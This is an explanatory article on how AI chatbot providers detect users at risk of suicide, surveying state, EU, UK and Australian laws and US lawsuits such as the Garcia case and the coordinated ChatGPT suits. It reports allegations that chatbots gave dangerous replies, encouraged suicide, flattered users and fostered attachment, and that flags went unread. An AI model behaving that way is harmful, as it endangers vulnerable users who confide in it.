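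Evidence from real use is harder to publish but more valuable. A provider would have to include conversations its systems did not flag, since those contain the failures it doesn't know about. Few conversations involve any risk, so reading purely at random would be slow. Clinicians could instead read a large share of the flagged conversations and a smaller random sample of the rest.

Suppose a provider's systems flag 10,000 of a million conversations. Clinicians read 5,000 of the 990,000 unflagged ones and find two people at risk, which suggests that the systems missed about 400 people in total. Because this estimate rests on only two cases, the true number could plausibly be as low as 50 or as high as 1,400. The provider should publish that range and have clinicians read more unflagged conversations if it wants a better estimate.

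For each person at risk, the clinicians should record what the chatbot replied, whether a helpline appeared, whether a reviewer saw the case and how long any alert took. The provider could then publish the totals without revealing anyone's conversation, but an outside auditor would have to read some conversations to confirm them. Asking users for permission first, as Slingshot did, would protect their privacy but leave out anyone who refused.

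## What laws and courts require

Twelve American states had passed laws on companion chatbots by September 2026 (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*). All twelve require providers to detect users who express suicidal thoughts or an urge to self-harm and refer them to crisis services. Few require anything more after the referral. The laws came too late for Adam Raine and most of the others whose families have sued. Those suits rely mainly on older rules about negligence and defective products, which no court appears to have applied to ChatGPT at trial.

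Many of these laws were written with artificial friends in mind, so it isn't always obvious whether they cover a general assistant.

| Law | In force | Is ChatGPT covered? |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | January 2026 | Very probably |
| California, Adam's Law | January 2027; most duties from July 2027 | Very probably |
| New York, first law | November 2025 | Arguable |
| New York, second law | January 2027 | Probably, for users under 18 |
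| Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska | 2027 | Yes, on their wording |
| Georgia, Oregon, Rhode Island, Washington | 2027 | Probably |
| Hawaii | 2026 | Probably |
| EU, AI Act's ban on harmful manipulation | February 2025 | Yes |
| UK, Online Safety Act | In stages, mostly 2025 | Partly |
| Australia, online safety codes | March 2026 | Depends on its assessed risk |

### California's duties on paper

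California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives "adaptive, human-like responses" and "is capable of meeting a user's social needs". The law exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical help, some video-game characters and simple voice assistants. Eichen and Leong (2026) point out in *Adam's Law* that the definition depends on what a chatbot can do, so a company can't avoid the law by marketing its product as a homework tool. ChatGPT remembers its users and some of them confide in it, so it very probably qualifies, as do the consumer versions of Claude and Gemini.

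An operator's main duty, regardless of the user's age, is to maintain a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content. It can't let its chatbot talk to anyone without one. The protocol must include a referral to a crisis service when a user expresses suicidal thoughts, and the operator must publish the details online. If the operator knows a user is a minor, it must also tell them they are talking to an AI, remind them to take a break at least every three hours, and take reasonable steps against sexual content.

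From July 2027, operators must send the state's Office of Suicide Prevention an annual report that gives the number of crisis referrals they issued and describes their protocols. The office will publish the data.

Anyone injured by a violation can sue for legal fees, a court order, and the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation. The law has no rule for counting violations. For a user with 300 flagged messages and no referrals, the minimum would be $300,000 if each missing referral counts as a violation, or $1,000 if the whole failure counts as one. After a death, the actual losses would usually be far higher than either amount.

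Suppose a 17-year-old registers as a 19-year-old, and over three months the provider's classifier flags 300 of his messages about suicide. The provider could meet every duty in the checklist below and still fail to protect him.

| Duty | What could satisfy it on paper | What could still happen to him |
|---|---|---|
| Maintain a protocol against self-harm content | A written protocol and a classifier that blocks some replies | He gets a dangerous reply that the classifier underrates |
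| Refer users who express suicidal thoughts | The same helpline notice every time | He dismisses it 300 times and nothing else changes |
| Publish the protocol | A web page that gives no thresholds or staffing | Outsiders can't tell that nobody reads the flags |
| Remind known minors to take breaks | A reminder on accounts registered to minors | He gets no reminder |
| Measure suicidal ideation with evidence-based methods | A validated list of warning signs | His score rises every week and triggers nothing new |
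| Report referrals annually, from July 2027 | One total for all users | His 300 referrals look like one each for 300 people |

The first row is the most disputable. A provider would argue that the law requires a protocol but doesn't guarantee that it will work. His family could answer that a protocol that keeps letting dangerous replies through isn't one "for preventing" them. The family's reading fits the law's purpose better, but a court would still have to decide how many failures the law allows.

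According to an analysis from the California Legislature, an earlier version of the bill would have required operators to report how often they detected suicidal ideation and how often the chatbot itself brought the subject up. It would also have required regular outside audits. The final law requires operators to report only the number of referrals. If they had to publish detections alongside referrals, anyone could see roughly how often a provider noticed a risk and didn't even show a phone number.

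### Adam's Law

On 10 September 2026, California's governor signed a second law, SB 1119, which the Legislature had named after Adam Raine. OpenAI supported it. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), an operator that determines there is a "credible and imminent threat" to a child must notify a linked parent (unless that would put the child at risk of serious harm), give the child a quick way to reach the 988 crisis line, or do both. A provider with a one-touch helpline button could therefore comply without telling any parent. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, overstated the duty by reporting that operators will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm.

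The duty also begins only when the operator "determines" that the threat exists, and a high classifier score may not count as a determination. If it doesn't, a provider could avoid the duty by ignoring its flags. Courts could prevent this by treating a sufficiently clear flag as a determination.

Other parts of the law would help the 17-year-old in the example more. Operators must either determine users' ages or give everyone the protections for children. Eichen and Leong expect operators to rely largely on age signals from phones and app stores. California's draft rules reject a self-declared age as proof for people who use a browser.

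By default, a child's chatbot must have long-term memory and push notifications switched off and limit the child to one hour per session and two hours a day. Only a linked parent can change these settings. OpenAI currently leaves memory on for teenagers in most places, so it will have to change that default for teenagers in California, with some flexibility for 16- and 17-year-olds. It can keep its safety summaries, because the law allows chatbots to retain information needed to keep a child safe. The law makes no explicit exception to the two-hour limit for a child in crisis, so a provider should at least keep the helpline on screen after the chat stops.

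An operator must keep the relevant conversations for at least three years if it has alerted a parent, or if it knows of a child's death or serious self-harm linked to the chatbot. This should help families who would otherwise struggle to find out what happened.

Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and up to $15,000 for an intentional one. If a failure affected 100,000 children, the penalty could reach $500 million if it was negligent or $1.5 billion if it was intentional. Large operators must also have their first independent audit by 2029.

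The new law repeals SB 243's duties towards known minors on 1 January 2027, but most of the replacements don't start until 1 July. California therefore seems to have no rule requiring break reminders for minors during those six months. The gap probably matters little, since similar reminders have had small effects elsewhere and companies can keep showing them voluntarily.

### New York and the other states

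New York's first law requires "reasonable efforts for detecting and addressing" suicidal ideation, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701*. A referral is the minimum, and the attorney general could argue that "addressing" suicidal ideation requires more than another referral when someone has already ignored 50. Violations can cost up to $15,000 a day, according to Mitrani's *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*.

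The law covers systems that simulate a sustained human relationship. This is narrower than California's test, which depends on what a chatbot is capable of. OpenAI could argue that it built ChatGPT as an assistant, but that is harder to argue after Sam Altman promised in October 2025 that ChatGPT would be able to act more like a friend.

New York's governor signed a second law in October 2026. LaCasse reported in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that it bars twelve categories of chatbot features for minors, including any that encourage self-harm. Providers must check users' ages and offer at least one method that doesn't need a government document. The law firm Fox Rothschild says the law covers AI companions that give ongoing, adaptive responses, which comes close to describing ChatGPT. The banned features also include flattery and implying a personal relationship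 with the user. If these bans work, they could limit the kind of attachment that Zane Shamblin's family describes, which a self-harm classifier wouldn't detect.

Laws in five states (Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska) cover any bot that simulates human conversation, which avoids most of the argument over what counts as a companion. Connecticut also forbids companies to offer such a bot to minors if they could reasonably foresee that it "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. A company would find it hard to claim that it couldn't foresee such an interaction if its own tests had produced one.

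Oregon has the most useful rule for someone who has already ignored a helpline referral. Its law and Washington's take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). If a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after receiving crisis resources, an Oregon provider must have an "additional intervention" based on clinical best practice. Colorado and Georgia also require escalation procedures for repeated or severe signs of crisis, according to Tobey and colleagues. A provider could still choose a weak intervention, but it could no longer just keep repeating the same referral.

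### The EU, Britain and Australia

The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that manipulate people, or exploit weaknesses due to age or disability, in ways that cause or are likely to cause significant harm. The ban covers both ChatGPT and companion apps. But it doesn't require providers to look for suicidal users, and an ordinary failure to notice one would be hard to treat as a violation.

The EU's new product liability rules may matter more to bereaved families. The rules treat software, including AI, as a product, and apply to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. A family could claim for a death or for medically recognized psychological harm. A court could order a company to disclose evidence. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the court could also presume that a defect caused the harm, as long as the family shows this is likely.

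Britain's Online Safety Act requires the services it covers to tackle illegal content that encourages suicide, and to keep children from content that promotes self-harm or gives instructions for it. The Act covers services where users share content with each other, such as Character.AI, and services that search the web, which probably include ChatGPT's search function. A private conversation with a chatbot that offers neither sharing nor web search can fall outside the Act. The government announced in February 2026 that it would extend the duties on illegal content to all chatbots.

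In Australia, codes that took effect in March 2026 require AI companion services to keep minors away from sexual content and material that promotes suicide or self-harm, and to check ages where the risk is high enough. A general assistant's duties depend on how likely it is to generate such material. The regulator had already ordered four companion companies, including Character.AI, to explain how they protect children.

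### Congress and the Federal Trade Commission

Congress was considering several chatbot proposals in September 2026, according to Tobey and colleagues, and none appears to have become law by early December. Two bills introduced in 2025 show the main approaches. The GUARD Act would ban AI companions for minors, require age checks for chatbots generally, and make it a crime to offer a chatbot knowing, or recklessly disregarding, that it encourages suicide. ChatGPT would fall under the age checks, though perhaps not the ban. The AI LEAD Act would define AI systems, including general assistants, as products, which would answer one of the main questions in the lawsuits. Any bill that this Congress doesn't pass lapses in early January 2027.

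In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, opened an inquiry and ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test and monitor their chatbots' effects on children. The agency can issue such orders to study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. It doesn't appear to have published any findings yet, but the companies' answers could include unpublished evidence about detection and review.

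### The Garcia ruling and the settlements

The most important American ruling so far came in Megan Garcia's suit against Character.AI and Google. In May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let most of the claims proceed, including negligence and defective design. She dismissed a claim that the companies had intentionally inflicted emotional distress. She also let Garcia pursue Google on the theory that it had supplied a component of the product.

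At this stage, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether they amount to a valid claim. Conway therefore didn't decide what caused Sewell Setzer's death, and her ruling under Florida law doesn't bind the California judge hearing the ChatGPT cases.

Character.AI and Google settled the case in January 2026, before it reached trial. They settled several other suits involving minors at about the same time, according to the New York State Senate's *AI Chatbot Ban for Minors Passes Internet & Technology Committee*. The families may have received compensation years sooner than they would have through a trial, but the settlements also ended the best early chance for an appeals court to review Conway's reasoning.

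### The coordinated ChatGPT cases

Reports differ on how many ChatGPT suits the San Francisco court first grouped together. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counted 13 after the hearing on 30 January. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), issued four days later, lists 12. A footnote probably explains the difference. The lawyers had added a suit by Taylor Rose Knowlton to a spreadsheet, but the judge left it out because the lawyers hadn't supplied proof of proper notice.

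The proceeding, officially JCCP 5431, lets one judge manage the exchange of evidence and the legal questions that the suits share. OpenAI supported the request, but the Raines and First County Bank, the plaintiff in another suit, opposed it. Their reasons aren't in the order, but the Raines had sued months before the others and may have feared delay. The judge then paused every case until the court system assigned a permanent judge.

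That judge, Ethan Schulman, had 33 cases by 1 December, according to The San Francisco Focal. He doesn't appear to have set a public trial date yet or ruled on whether ChatGPT is a product.

States have also sued. Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026, and eight attorneys general sued OpenAI over two days that October. Florida has sued both OpenAI and Altman, according to CBS News. The states' suits could force a company to change its safeguards sooner than the families' cases could, because the states' suits depend less on what caused a particular death.

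### Is a chatbot a product?

Under strict liability, the maker of a defective product can owe damages even if it was careful. The rule generally doesn't apply to services, and OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service. The families argue that ChatGPT's memory, its human-like warmth and its tendency to agree with users are design choices, like the shape of a car's fuel tank.

American courts have long been reluctant to treat words as products. In 1991, a federal appeals court rejected a product liability claim by two people who needed liver transplants after relying on a guidebook to wild mushrooms. Conway therefore allowed product claims about defects in the app itself, but not about the ideas its characters express in conversations.

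Her distinction would fit the evidence about flags quite well. A system that records hundreds of warnings but is not built to act on them has a design problem, whatever the chatbot wrote. A claim that one reply encouraged suicide is harder to separate from the reply's wording. If Schulman decides that ChatGPT is a service, the families can still sue for negligence, but they will have to prove that OpenAI acted unreasonably.

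Since January 2026, California has barred companies such as OpenAI from arguing in their defence that an AI system caused the harm autonomously.

### Is its output protected speech?

The US Constitution protects much offensive and even dangerous speech. In 1988, a California appeals court threw out a suit by parents who blamed Ozzy Osbourne's music for their son's suicide, partly because the songs were protected and weren't aimed at causing suicide. Character.AI similarly argued that its users have a right to receive its chatbots' words.

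Conway wrote that she was "not prepared" to treat the output as speech at that point in the case. Even if a chatbot's replies are speech, the Osbourne case is a poor comparison, because a chatbot answers one person, who may just have disclosed a plan, while a singer releases the same song to everyone. Massachusetts' highest court held in 2019 that the Constitution didn't protect a young woman who pressed her boyfriend by phone and text to kill himself. But she acted deliberately, and a language model may have no intention in the legal sense.

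Free speech is a weaker defence for a missing safeguard than for something a chatbot said, because a family that complains that nobody reviewed a flag isn't asking the court to punish an opinion. Laws that restrict what chatbots express, such as New York's ban on flattering minors, are more likely to face a serious constitutional challenge than laws that require a helpline number.

Companies may also invoke Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from liability for what other people post. That protection seems ill-suited to replies generated by the company's own model.

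### Does a flag create a duty to act?

American law generally doesn't require people to rescue a stranger, even if they know about the danger. Therapists are an exception in some situations because of their relationship with the patient. But in 1988, California's Supreme Court held that church counsellors who had talked with a suicidal young man had no legal duty to refer him to a professional. OpenAI could argue that a chatbot is even less like a therapist than those counsellors were.

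The families have two good answers. First, the counsellors hadn't sold a product to hundreds of millions of people, and the families allege that ChatGPT made the danger worse. A company whose product increases a risk has a duty of reasonable care, even if it otherwise owes little to strangers. Second, the new state laws create duties, though they generally can't be applied to earlier deaths. Mathias Habib died in April 2026, after SB 243 took effect, but he lived in Lebanon, so his family may not be able to rely on it.

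Even if flags don't create a duty by themselves, they can show that a suicide was foreseeable and that a further step, such as having someone read the conversation, would have been reasonable. They could also support punitive damages, which punish conscious disregard for safety, if staff knew that the system regularly recorded such cases and did nothing. To use the scores this way, the Raines need evidence that OpenAI had them while Adam was alive.

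If the law ties liability too closely to what a company knows, a company could protect itself by not looking for signs of self-harm risk. Laws that require detection reduce this risk, and courts can also ask what a reasonable company would have detected.

Four of the first eight suits also rely on a California law that makes it a crime to deliberately aid or encourage suicide, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. Breaking a safety law can count as negligence without further proof of carelessness. But it is difficult to prove that OpenAI acted deliberately, because unread flags may show indifference without showing that anyone at the company wanted a user to die.

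### How cause is shown in a suicide

Courts traditionally treated suicide as the person's own act, so no one else's negligence could be its legal cause. California courts have made exceptions, for example when the defendant's negligence produced an uncontrollable suicidal impulse, or when the defendant had a specific duty to guard against suicide, as a psychiatric hospital does. A 1960 appeals court decision also made causation easier to prove against a defendant who had meant to cause serious mental distress. That decision may not help the Raines, though they allege intentional misconduct, because a company that weakened safeguards to keep users engaged didn't necessarily intend to distress those users.

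The families need to show that a chatbot was a substantial factor in the death, and the evidence they need depends on which failure they allege. If a family claims the chatbot supplied a method, the transcript can show what the person learned and when, and the company will reply that the same facts were available elsewhere. If a family claims nobody acted on flags, it has to prove what an intervention would have changed. Experts would need to work out when a reasonable reviewer would have seen the case, whom the provider could have contacted, and whether that person would have had time to help. Two weeks of rising flags and a parent in the next room would make a much stronger case than a single flag an hour before the death.
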